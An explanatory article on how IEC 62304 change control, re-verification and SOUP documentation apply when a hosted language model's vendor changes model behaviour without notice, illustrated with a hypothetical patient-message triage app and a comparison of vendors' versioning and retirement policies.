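# IEC 62304 Change Control and Regression Re-Verification When a Vendor Silently Updates the Language Model

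## Medical device software, hosted language models and silent updates

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. Its change procedure, which starts from a change the manufacturer knows about, requires the manufacturer to work out what the change could affect, test the software again and release a new version.

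Some devices now rely on a hosted model, which is a language model that runs on another company's computers and is accessed over the internet. A silent update happens when that company, the vendor, changes something on its side without telling the device manufacturer. The device may then give different answers even though the manufacturer has not changed it.

### When software counts as a medical device

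Software's intended purpose determines whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) reproduces the legal definition, which covers any article that its maker intends for diagnosing disease or other conditions, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Congress removed some software functions from that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, so many health apps fall outside it.

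The definition in IEC 62304 is similar and adds monitoring and alleviating disease. *All you need to know about IEC 62304 compliant software development*, a guide from the digital health company Extra Horizon, reproduces it along with the standard's definition of a manufacturer. The manufacturer is whoever is responsible for designing, making, packaging or labelling the device, even if a third party does the work for them. A company that uses a vendor's language model in its device is therefore still the manufacturer of the whole device.

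### What IEC 62304 is for, and who relies on it

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the consolidated text now in use, sets requirements for processes and contains no accuracy target. Manufacturers must carry out and record planning, design, testing, release, maintenance, risk management, version and change control, and problem handling, but they may choose their own development method, organisation and document formats. Assessors judge compliance by inspecting the records and the processes behind them. Other standards cover validation of the finished device, which is outside the scope of this one.

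IEC considers maintenance as important as development because many incidents in the field stem from service or maintenance, "including inappropriate software updates and upgrades". The committee therefore had bad updates in mind from the start, but only the manufacturer's own.

Use of IEC 62304 is voluntary, but ignoring it makes a manufacturer's work harder. The FDA asks companies seeking to market a device to describe how they develop, version and maintain their software, but accepts a declaration of conformity to particular clauses of the standard instead. A company that writes the description should still cover "regression analysis and testing" after software changes, so the FDA expects re-testing either way. A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to show that what worked before still works. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

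In the European Union, notified bodies, which member states designate to examine medical devices and their manufacturers, do much of the assessing. The EU has not harmonised the 2015 version of IEC 62304, meaning it does not yet appear in the EU's Official Journal as a recognised way of showing conformity with the law. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, nevertheless described it in July 2026 as the state of the art. The working group on the second edition received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another draft, and the institute thinks publication may be delayed until 2029.

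### The three safety classes

How much of the standard applies depends on how badly the software could hurt someone. IEC's 2015 amendment has the manufacturer place each software system in one of three classes according to the worst case:

- Class A: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or it can, but the risk is acceptable once safeguards outside the software have done their work.
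- Class B: an unacceptable risk remains after those outside safeguards, and the possible harm falls short of serious injury.
- Class C: an unacceptable risk remains, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

To determine the safety class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. The assumption applies only to classification, which the Johner Institute finds manufacturers tend to miss. Safeguards outside the software system can be hardware, an independent software system or a health care procedure, and a manufacturer may add one and then reclassify. Higher classes have more requirements. For example, class A software needs no documented architecture, while class C software needs a design detailed enough to build each unit correctly.

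In a hypothetical product, a clinic's patients write messages in an app, and the software sends each message to a hosted model and flags the ones that need same-day care. Staff read flagged messages at once and the rest within two working days. In the worst case, a patient describes the start of a heart attack and the software does not flag the message, so it waits two days. That risk puts the software in class C. If a nurse reads every message on the day it arrives, the clinic has a safeguard outside the software and the manufacturer could argue for a lower class, but the clinic then has less need for the product. The FDA has already cleared a first real device with a patient-facing language model.

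The revision may drop these classes. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft with two levels, the first roughly replacing class A and the second replacing B and C. The FDA already sorts software into its own basic and enhanced documentation levels, which is one reason it does not ask for conformity with the complete standard.

### How a hosted model produces an answer

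A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed, and a procedure for using them. Its input is called a prompt. In the example, the prompt consists of a system prompt written by the manufacturer, followed by the patient's message. The University of Virginia's Research Computing service defines a system prompt as a hidden prompt that sets the model's rules of behaviour for the whole conversation. Here the manufacturer might use it to describe what counts as urgent and request a one-word verdict.

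The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt it computes a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z is a token's score and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. The serving software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This drawing is called sampling. Because of it, two identical requests can bring back different answers.

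If a model chooses between only two tokens, "urgent" with a score of 2 and "routine" with a score of 1, it answers "urgent" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. If a change on the vendor's side lowers the score of "urgent" from 2 to 1.5, the share of "urgent" answers at a temperature of 1 falls from 73% to 62%, with no error message. Near a temperature of zero, the answers don't visibly change until the score of "urgent" drops below that of "routine", and then every answer to that message flips to "routine". At a low temperature, small shifts in the scores can therefore go unnoticed and then abruptly change the answers to borderline messages.

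Setting the temperature to zero reduces randomness, but Real Python, a programming tutorial site, cautions that it does not make results fully deterministic. Some newer models also do not allow it. Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature either. That model also does not return the probabilities of its tokens, so a manufacturer using it in the example could not directly observe the drop from 73% to 62%. The manufacturer would see only one word per message and would have to infer the drop from many messages.

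A hosted model's answers depend on its weights, its sampling settings and the serving stack, which is the software, hardware, numerical precision and routing that turn weights into answers. The vendor runs the whole stack. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists a request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among the parts that can change over time. It warns that such updates occasionally "produce minor differences in observable behavior" while the model's name and weights stay the same. A difference that is minor across all of a vendor's customers may still matter to a patient whose message falls close to a decision threshold.

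### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

A program that calls a hosted model must name either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version that the vendor commits not to change, and calling it by its exact name is known as pinning. An alias is a name that the vendor may point to a newer version at any time. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved it in June, August and October 2026, and each time recommended other models for production use. In its 2025 wording, Anthropic's *Models overview* advised using specific versions in production because Anthropic's aliases typically moved within a week of a new release.

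A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Snapshot names used to include a date, but Anthropic dropped the date with the Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, even though the names have the same format. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" but lists only one name, the undated gpt-6-astra. A manufacturer therefore has to read the vendor's documentation for each model.

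An update is silent when the vendor does not tell the manufacturer about it. Vendors do announce some changes that leave a model's name the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier, encoded images. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A manufacturer that follows the changelog learns of such a repair.

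People in the medical device industry disagree about how much risk silent model updates pose. In OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025), the first hazard the consultant Oliver Eidel lists for a hosted model is that the provider updates the weights without informing the manufacturer, and the same requests start to produce different responses. Eidel thought pinning a dated version dealt with this, and that a vendor was very unlikely to alter such a version anyway. A senior contact at a notified body disagreed, worrying that a vendor might update the weights, cut answers short when it ran out of capacity, or end the business relationship. Some auditors who wrote to Eidel afterwards regarded a hosted model as one more external software library, with heavy logging and monitoring advisable. Others considered a hosted model unacceptable because, in their view,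 the manufacturer needs full control over the development life cycle.

One consultant with a firm view on the question gathered these anonymous opinions informally, so they show that assessors disagree but not how many hold each view. Eidel's case for pinning seems sound for the model weights, but it does not cover the serving stack, which Anthropic expects to change even when the model name is pinned.

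### Fewer flags one morning

The manufacturer of the message-flagging product released its current version eight months ago. The code, the system prompt and the model name in each request have not changed since then. The clinic receives about 1,000 messages a day, and the software usually flags about 60 of them. One Tuesday it flags 42. Every request gets a well-formed reply, and no alarm goes off.

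The daily count may have fallen because the patients have changed. For example, a wave of winter infections may have ended, or a holiday may have kept people from writing. Statisticians call this data shift, in which the inputs change but the model behaves as before. Behaviour drift is a change over time in the model's answers to the same inputs. Either can lower the daily count, so the count alone is not enough to tell which has occurred. Sending last month's messages through the software again would help, since those inputs are fixed, but a single repeat proves little because sampling alone can change some of the answers.

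Even if the cause is drift, the count doesn't show whether anyone is worse off, which is the critical question for a class C product. The model may have stopped raising 18 false alarms, started missing 18 people who need a doctor today, or done some of both.

The starting point of IEC 62304's procedure for changed software is a poor fit for a suspected silent update. The standard's maintenance diagram begins with a maintenance request, and the standard defines a change request as "a documented specification of a change to be made". Here, nobody at the manufacturer wrote such a specification or received such a request, and the change, if there was one, has already happened.

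Do the standard's duties to analyse, re-test and re-release still bind the manufacturer in this case? If so, does anything trigger them? And would rerunning the tests that the product passed eight months ago reveal the harm? The answers may differ, because a duty can bind a company that has no means of knowing it has arisen, and the software can pass a prompt re-test while it continues to miss patients.

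## How IEC 62304 turns a change into re-testing

FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) analyzed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those 242 (79%), a change made after the software's initial production and distribution introduced the defect. The figures predate IEC 62304, but the standard's rules on change are meant to prevent this kind of failure.

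Those rules are in the chapters on maintenance (clause 6), risk management (clause 7), configuration management (clause 8) and problem resolution (clause 9). The tests themselves are in clause 5, on development. The Johner Institute complains that the standard explains poorly how these processes fit together, and that many manufacturers do not understand why clauses 6 and 9 both contain requirements for problem reports. One written procedure can cover most of the steps from a change to re-testing. OpenRegulatory's *SOP Change Management*, a template for manufacturers, covers 13 clauses from all four chapters.

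### An edited threshold, step by step

Suppose the message-flagging app also asks patients for their temperature. A rule in ordinary code flags every message with a reading of 39.5 °C or more, regardless of the model's output. A doctor at the clinic complains that a patient with a reading of 39.2 °C waited two days and turned out to have pneumonia, so the manufacturer considers lowering the threshold to 39.0 °C.

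The table shows what the standard requires for that edit, clause by clause. The letters show which safety classes each clause has applied to since the 2015 amendment, as listed in OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*.

| Step | Clauses and classes | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and investigate | 6.2.1, 6.2.2, 9.1, 9.2 (A, B, C) | The doctor's complaint | A problem report, a documented investigation and a change request |
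| Analyse | 6.2.3, 7.4.1 (A, B, C); 7.4.2, 7.4.3 (B, C) | The change request and the existing risk analysis | A list of effects, new causes of harm and affected safeguards |
| Approve | 6.2.4, 8.2.1 (A, B, C) | The analysed request | A recorded approval or refusal |
| Implement | 6.3.1, 8.2.2 (A, B, C) | The approved request | A new version of the rule and a list of the work to repeat |
| Re-test | 5.6.6 (B, C); 5.7.3, 8.2.3 (A, B, C) | The new version and the earlier tests | Test records and any new problem reports |
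| Re-release | 6.3.2 (A, B, C), by way of 5.8 | Complete test records and a list of known faults | A documented, archived new version |

A complaint does not automatically lead to a change. Problem resolution can start with a fault found in integration testing, a fault found in system testing, or feedback on released software, according to a flowchart in Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), which experts from notified bodies and industry wrote and the standard's working group reviewed. The manufacturer may reject a report as a misunderstanding, an error or an insignificant event. Here the investigation confirms that the rule worked as designed but the design was wrong, so the manufacturer writes a change request.

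A change request can also begin without a complaint. In answer to a manufacturer's question, Team-NB wrote that even refactoring, which tidies code without altering what it does, requires a formal change request. Team-NB explains in the same document that the standard does not distinguish between significant and insignificant changes. The manufacturer must assess the possible effects of any change, and that assessment determines how much work follows.

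Clause 7.4 requires the manufacturer to analyze whether the change introduces new potential causes of a hazardous situation, calls for new safeguards, or could interfere with existing ones. Lowering the threshold can protect patients, but it might also add ten flags a day to the usual 60, and the longer queue could delay the response to the patient with the heart attack. The manufacturer might respond by sorting flagged messages so that those the model marked urgent come first.

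Under clause 8.2.1, the manufacturer may change a configuration item only in response to an approved change request. A configuration item is a component that the manufacturer identifies uniquely and keeps under change control. In OpenRegulatory's template, the product manager, the head of software development and a regulatory affairs manager decide whether to approve the request and whether a notified body must be involved.

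The manufacturer then makes the edit and identifies the work that it has to repeat. Clause 5.6.6 requires regression tests whenever software units are put together. Under clause 5.7.3, the manufacturer tests the complete software system to show that the change fixed the problem and had no unintended side effects. That clause is worded for changes made during system testing, but clause 8.2.3 extends it to later changes. Clause 8.2.3 also requires re-verification, which means repeating any verification that the change has invalidated. Clause 5.7.3 did not apply to class A software until 2015.

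Tests of the threshold would include readings of 38.9, 39.0 and 39.5 °C and a message with no reading. IEC 62304 requires the record of each system test to state the software version, the relevant hardware and software configuration, the tools, the date and the person responsible, so that someone else could repeat it.

A changed version must go through the same release checks as the first one. Clause 5.8, which OpenRegulatory sums up as "ensure that all stuff is done", requires the manufacturer to complete verification, document known faults and archive the version.

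### How the architecture limits the re-testing

The manufacturer does not have to repeat every test after every edit. Suppose the product has five units: the form that patients fill in, the temperature rule, a unit that sends the message to the model and reads the verdict, a unit that combines the verdict with the temperature result, and the queue that staff see. The new threshold changes what the temperature rule passes to the combining unit and how many messages reach the queue, so those three units need re-testing. The unit that calls the model receives nothing from the temperature rule, so the manufacturer can argue against re-testing it.

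That argument depends on the units being separate. The standard calls this segregation, and Team-NB describes three kinds: functional (a software wrapper blocks features that the system should not use), logical (separate memory) and physical (separate processors). The manufacturer has to demonstrate that the units have no significant side effects on each other through control flow, data flow or shared resources. LDRA's *IEC 62304 (Medical Device Software Compliance)* (2023) reproduces the standard's own example, in which a class C system splits into one item with limited safety implications and one that is highly safety critical, and the critical item splits again. The standard formally requires manufacturers to identify segregation only for class C software, and it does so to control risk, though segregation also reduces testing.

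In its 2002 guidance, excerpted in Elsmar's *SOFTWARE VALIDATION AFTER A CHANGE*, the FDA warns that a small local change can have a large effect on the whole system, and asks for regression tests of "unchanged but vulnerable portions".

A language model makes that boundary harder to draw even when the manufacturer makes the change. If the fever threshold were a sentence in the system prompt instead of a number in the code, editing it could also change the model's verdict on a message about chest pain. The architecture would still show which unit received the edit, but not which messages the edit affected.

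### Four premises behind the chain

The edit to the temperature rule goes smoothly because four things are true of it:

- Somebody knows of the change. The manufacturer wrote the change request.
- The changed item is identified. The temperature rule has a name, an old version and a new version.
- The effects can be bounded. Three units need re-testing, and the manufacturer can explain why the other two do not.
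- A repeated test is informative. The rule gives the same result for 39.0 °C every time, so a failed test points to a fault.

These four conditions follow from how each step in IEC 62304 uses the output of the one before, though the standard does not list them as conditions. An analysis needs a described change, and a decision on which tests to repeat needs an analysis. In 2006, all four would have been almost self-evident for software that a manufacturer built and shipped itself.

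### The same steps after a silent update

Suppose the vendor changed its serving stack the night before the Tuesday when the clinic's flags fell from about 60 to 42, and the model now gives "urgent" a slightly lower score.

Nobody writes a change request for a silent model update. OpenRegulatory's template lets anyone in the company propose a change, but the person who made this one works for the vendor. The update can enter the chain only through a problem report, perhaps because a nurse mentions an unusually quiet morning. The manufacturer has to evaluate that remark and may reject it as insignificant, which would be understandable after one low count.

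If the manufacturer does open a problem report, clause 9.2 requires it to investigate the cause. Any resulting change request will ask for a repair, such as a reworded system prompt or a move to another snapshot. The repair then goes through the chain as usual, but the vendor's own change never does, and patients' messages keep going to the changed model in the meantime.

Clause 8.2.1 requires approval before a change, but a silent update takes effect before the manufacturer can approve it, and refusing approval afterwards does not restore the old behaviour. The vendor's internal sign-off cannot replace the manufacturer's approval. Team-NB allows a manufacturer to delegate almost any task to a subcontractor, but lists approving change requests among the exceptions. A vendor that has never seen the device's requirements would also be poorly placed to approve the change.

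The manufacturer's configuration records show no change in eight months, so they cannot help identify what changed. The product therefore has two behaviours under the same version number. The test records have the same weakness, because the software version entry can contain only the name the vendor supplies, and that name did not change.

Because the architecture lets the patient form and the temperature rule run without the model, the manufacturer can still leave them out of the re-testing. Everything that depends on the model's verdict is in doubt, and the manufacturer can't tell which of the model's behaviors changed. The update may have affected how it handles messages about chest pain, messages in Spanish, very long messages, or all of them slightly. Without a description of the change, the safety analysis under clause 7.4 has to treat every hazard involving the model as open again.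 This is defensible but expensive, because the analysis no longer reduces the amount of testing.

Repeated tests are also weaker evidence here than they were for the temperature rule, because sampling alone can change a verdict. Even if every verdict stays the same, the test set may contain too few borderline messages to reveal a change. Re-testing is still worthwhile, but the missing change request is the more basic problem, because without one the manufacturer has no reason to run the tests.

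### Whether the duties lapse or merely lie idle

A manufacturer whose vendor updates the model might conclude that its duties under the standard have lapsed, since it changed nothing itself, and the wording offers some support for this. Clause 8.2.1 restricts what the manufacturer may change, and clause 6.3 concerns modifications that the manufacturer implements, so neither fits a change made by another company.

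The case against that reading seems stronger. Clause 7.4 requires an analysis of changes to the device's software and does not limit it to changes the manufacturer made. It expressly includes changes to SOUP (software of unknown provenance), meaning a component that was not developed for the device or that lacks adequate development records. Team-NB's answer that any change requires an assessment has no exception for changes by others, and the same document leaves final responsibility for the software system with the manufacturer. This argument assumes that a hosted model counts as part of the device's software. If it does not, it is hard to see what the manufacturer verified before release, since the model makes the decision that the product exists to make.

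It is more accurate to say that the duties still bind the manufacturer but nothing triggers them, although a few run all the time and need no change request. Clause 6.2.1 requires the manufacturer to monitor feedback on released software, document it and evaluate whether it reveals a problem. Clause 9.6 requires the manufacturer to analyse problem reports for trends. Both clauses apply to all three safety classes, and Team-NB lists documenting and evaluating feedback among the tasks that the manufacturer cannot delegate. Team-NB also says that a project that carries out these processes "cannot end until the end-of-life of the product".

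However, feedback is a poor way to detect this product's most serious failure, which is missing an urgent message. An urgent message without a flag looks like any other in the two-day queue, so staff don't notice the error. The patient who waited may blame the clinic or never learn that software was involved. Staff do notice and complain about too many false alarms, because these create extra work. A manufacturer that relies on complaints will therefore tend to hear about the less dangerous error first.

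Under clause 6.1, the manufacturer writes a maintenance plan with its own procedures for handling feedback and its own criteria for deciding when feedback is a problem. The plan could treat the daily flag count as feedback, or the results of sending a fixed set of stored messages to the model every night, and set a level at which somebody must open a problem report. A silent update could then lead to a problem report without a nurse having to notice a change first. Team-NB's description of maintenance under the standard as more "preventive" than in general IT fits this approach, although it dates from 2013 and does not discuss hosted models.

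But clause 6 does not require a manufacturer to do this. A company could collect complaints diligently, evaluate each one, keep complete records and still not find out for months that its model had changed.

### The second edition

The second edition of IEC 62304 is unlikely to add that obligation, going by what its drafters and the standards bodies have published. It is also some years away. ISS's *Health software*, the Serbian standards body's copy of the IEC project record, shows the project cleared for its first committee draft on 25 April 2025 and gives 29 May 2026 as the date of a committee draft stage. National committees comment on a committee draft, which is an early version of the standard, and two rounds of voting normally follow. The Johner Institute does not expect the final draft before 2028, and IEC forecast publication in October 2028.

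Some commercial pages give much earlier dates. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gives late 2026 as the earliest publication date and 22 May 2026 as the start of the final draft stage. That conflicts with the project record, which lists a committee draft dated a week later. It also conflicts with the estimate of Christian Kaestner, one of 73 experts on the project team. In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, he hopes for completion by 2028 but adds that "you never know". He has reason to be cautious, because a previous attempt at a second edition stalled when the main parties could not agree. The record for the draft from that attempt, IEC's *Health software* (2021), now shows a decision to drop the project.

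The drafters have also retreated from binding rules on AI. According to Kaestner, the 2025 committee draft contained new requirements for AI planning. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the working draft had moved its AI material to an informative annex, which gives guidance but no mandatory requirements. This is a consultancy's article that relies on an account by VDE, the German electrotechnical association. It agrees with Jama Software's description of AI's small role as a deliberate choice.

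The draft covers products like the message-flagging app. Its scope statement, on the British standards body BSI's project page *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*, includes health software with AI and software that runs in the cloud. It excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI, for which manufacturers can turn to other standards. A general-purpose model's ability to recognise a heart attack in a patient's message seems to be such a characteristic. If so, the second edition would govern the process around the model but leave checking whether the model still works to other standards.

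According to the Johner Institute's comparison, the abandoned draft kept problem analysis, risk management of changes, change control and problem resolution under almost the same headings as the current standard. Kaestner describes two adjustments in the current project. The duty to inform users and regulators would become a duty to plan what to tell them and when. The text would also make clearer that manufacturers must control whatever they need to recreate the software, such as a compiler or source code. A manufacturer that rents a model over the internet cannot control the model's weights this way, and it is unclear how an assessor would apply the clarified rule in that case.

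Neither BSI's scope statement nor Kaestner's account mentions changes that a supplier makes on its own side. Unless a later draft covers them, a manufacturer working to the second edition would learn of a silent update as it does now, through whatever monitoring it had chosen to set up.

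## Whether a hosted model can be an identified software component

The argument that a manufacturer's duties survive a silent update assumes that the hosted model is part of the device's software. The model probably counts as SOUP, the standard's term for outside components, in which case the manufacturer has to keep a record of it. That record is hard to keep accurate because the vendor controls most of the information that belongs in it.

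### Software that the manufacturer never holds

The standard defines SOUP as a software item that is "already developed and generally available" and was not developed for the medical device. A previously developed item also counts if adequate records of its development are missing. Extra Horizon, which reproduces the full definition, gives examples that include Windows, Android, Bluetooth drivers and the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

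A general-purpose language model meets most of this definition. Anyone with an account can call it, the vendor did not build it for the message-flagging app, and the manufacturer has no records of its training. It is less clear whether the model is a "software item", which IEC's 2015 amendment defines as "any identifiable part of a computer program", including control data. Weights are arguably control data, since they are numbers that determine how a general program behaves. But that program runs in the vendor's data centre, and the manufacturer's app only exchanges text with it.

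The amendment's scope gives some support for including the model. It covers software that executes on a processor, without specifying whose, and applies regardless of how the software is delivered. However, its examples of delivery are network transmission, email, optical disks and memory chips, which all leave the customer with a copy, so the committee does not seem to have had hosted software in mind.

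A manufacturer could instead call the model an external component, like a hospital's record system, and document only the interface to it. This reading seems weak, because a manufacturer could then avoid the SOUP duties by running the riskiest part of its product on another company's servers.

The amendment also rules out classifying a complete medical device software system as SOUP, so a company whose product is little more than a system prompt around a vendor's model can't call the whole product SOUP and skip the development clauses.

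The amendment lets the manufacturer decide how finely to divide its software into items. For a hosted model, the manufacturer could define the item as the weights alone, which have a name that the vendor promises to keep fixed, but the device never runs the weights alone. Defining the item as the whole service, including the serving stack, covers what the device depends on and better describes what could hurt a patient, but nobody outside the vendor can name the service's version.

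### Filling in the record

Suppose the app calls gpt-5-2025-08-07, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows what the manufacturer could write under each SOUP clause. The performance figures are invented.

| Clause | What the standard requires | A possible entry | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3.3 | Functional and performance requirements | Returns "urgent" or "routine" for messages in English and Spanish; catches at least 98% of the urgent messages in a reference set; answers within ten seconds | Nothing |
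| 5.3.4 | The hardware and software that the item needs | Internet connection, version of the programming interface, client library, region | The vendor's processors, numerical precision and routing |
| 7.1.3 | A review of the supplier's published lists of known faults | Relevant notices from the vendor's changelog | A fault list for this version |
| 8.1.2 | A unique designator | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | The version of the serving stack |
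| 6.1 | A procedure for upgrades and obsolescence | Who reads the vendor's notices, and when testing of a replacement starts | Any power to refuse or postpone |

The manufacturer can write the requirements under clause 5.3.3 without any information from the vendor, and they are probably the most useful entry. A manufacturer that has written "98% of urgent messages" rather than "classifies messages correctly" knows what would count as a failure if the model changes.

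The environment entry needs more detail than a manufacturer might expect. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface removed the temperature setting and two related sampling settings. Requests that include them now return an error. A manufacturer that upgraded the interface but kept the same model could therefore lose a setting its verification relied on.

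Vendors also retire the tools they provide around a model. OpenAI let customers store prompts and run evaluations on its platform, then set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both services. It advised customers to move their prompts into their own application code. A medical device's system prompt should have been there from the start, because the manufacturer can then put it under change control. A company that kept its regression tests on OpenAI's platform had to move those too or lose the ability to repeat them.

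### What the designator fixes

When a manufacturer downloads a library, it can record a checksum alongside the version number. A checksum is a short value computed from the file that will almost certainly differ if anything in the file changes, so the manufacturer can recompute it years later to check that the file is the same. It can't do this for a hosted model because it has no file. The manufacturer sends the designator gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI determines which weights that refers to, so the manufacturer has to take OpenAI's word that the weights haven't changed.

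OpenAI's retirement policy does not define what a snapshot holds constant. Anthropic is more explicit and promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It also tells customers that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. This is awkward for a device manufacturer because the infrastructure is the one part without a version number.

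The designator should also include the platform, because identical weights may run on different serving stacks. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 had a longer name on Amazon's Bedrock service and a slightly different one on Google's cloud. For some newer models on Bedrock, the name also starts with "us." or "global.", depending on how Amazon routes requests between regions.

A manufacturer could record the platform, model name, interface version, region, request settings and system prompt version together, with the date it last verified the combination. This record would capture every change the manufacturer makes itself. The verification date is a poor substitute for a version number of the serving stack, but it shows how old the evidence is.

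### Lists of known faults

Clause 7.1.3 concerns fault lists that the supplier publishes. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* are fairly close in form, since they are meant to include bug fixes and known issues. But from 9 to 23 November 2026, every entry marked as a fix was for CodeMender, a coding tool, and none concerned how a model answers. OpenAI's September 2026 notice about faulty image encoding fits the clause better, because it named the two affected models and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. It was a single notice, though, and a manufacturer would have to search a changelog for others like it.

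If the vendor publishes no list, the manufacturer has nothing to review and can satisfy the clause without learning anything. Publishing a list would not fully solve this. A fault in a library usually appears under a definite condition, such as a date before 1970. A language model fails only some of the time, and its errors depend on the prompt around the message. OpenAI cannot know that its model, under this manufacturer's system prompt, tends to miss heart attacks that patients describe as indigestion.

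The manufacturer can sort the errors from its own verification by type to produce a list of the model's faults when used in its device. The clause doesn't require this list, but it would be more useful than anything a vendor is likely to publish.

### What vendors promise about versions

The maintenance plan under clause 6.1 depends on how long a model stays available and what happens afterwards. The table compares the rules on this from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Google has separate rules for its Gemini API and for Google Cloud's business platform.

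| Vendor | What stays fixed | Notice of retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not defined in the retirement policy | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Google (Gemini interface) | Stable models "usually don't change" | 2 weeks for previews; the model overview gives no period for stable models | Fail, or go to a newer model |
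| Google Cloud | Not defined in the retirement policy | Google announces a date once the next stable version is out | Typically fail |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Weights and programming interface | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Fail or go to a newer model, depending on the deployment |

Azure customers know a model's normal retirement date from its launch. Among the companies that develop the models, OpenAI promises the longest minimum notice, with exceptions. On 11 June 2026, it announced that gpt-5-2025-08-07 would shut down on 11 December, 16 months after the date in the model's name. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 received three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. They appear to be generally available models, which should get six months. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gives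 no reason for the difference.

The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of gpt-5-2025-08-07, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A manufacturer that had started verifying GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer then had to choose between finishing with a model that was no longer the recommended replacement and starting again with GPT-6.1 Sol.

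Anthropic gives short notice before retiring a model, but a manufacturer can plan around it. Each retirement announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus each received about six months in 2025. For models still in service, Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire them. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is one year after release. If a manufacturer chose that model on its first day and needed nine months for verification and regulatory clearance, it could count on only three months of use. With Azure's 18 months, it could count on nine.

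Sixty days may be too short to verify a replacement for a class C product, and the manufacturer may also need a regulator's approval. A sensible procedure under clause 6.1 would therefore have the manufacturer start testing the next model before any notice arrives. The manufacturer can partly automate reading the notices, since OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date.

### When an old name reaches a new model

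Google's practice is the most troubling for a device manufacturer. In its July 2026 model overview, Google recommended that production apps use a specific stable model, such as gemini-3.5-flash. By 8 October, according to Google's changelog, requests for gemini-3.5-flash were going to gemini-3.6-flash, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for 56 days. No earlier changelog entry announced either switch, although Google may have emailed its customers.

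On 18 September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. On 2 November, it gave 29 days' notice that it would also redirect gemini-2.5-pro requests to gemini-3.8-flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's announcements. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October as its most capable model, will start going to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, 63 days after Argon's release.

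Google announces these updates, so they are not strictly silent, but a manufacturer that misses the announcement may get no other signal. Its requests keep working and the answers are still well formed, while the SOUP record lists a model that the device no longer uses. Some requests to gemini-2.5-pro may fail after the switch, because the newer model does not accept the old sampling settings. For a medical device, this would be better than an unnoticed switch, because somebody would notice the failure.

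The same name can also refer to different models within one company. On 16 November, Google Cloud's release notes still listed gemini-3.7-flash and gemini-3.8-flash as separate supported models. An app that requested gemini-3.7-flash therefore probably reached one model through Google Cloud and another through the Gemini interface. A customer reported in a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, that one Google page gave 20 October 2026 as a model's retirement date and another gave none.

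Azure gives customers more control over upgrades. Microsoft upgrades standard deployments automatically when a model version retires, and on 31 March 2026 it moved deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1 this way. Customers can instead choose the NoAutoUpgrade setting, under which the deployment stops working on the retirement date. Provisioned deployments, for which customers reserve capacity, never upgrade automatically.

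A device manufacturer should almost always prefer the deployment that stops. If the message-flagging app gets an error, it can tell staff that flagging is down and that they need to read every message. If it gets verdicts from a model that nobody verified, staff will trust them as they trusted the earlier ones. Stopping only works if the manufacturer has built the fallback, and a clinic that relies on the software may not have enough nurses to read 1,000 messages.

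Microsoft also makes the strongest promise about the serving stack, that security patches do not affect a generally available model's outputs. The promise does not cover other changes to the stack, and a customer would have trouble checking it.

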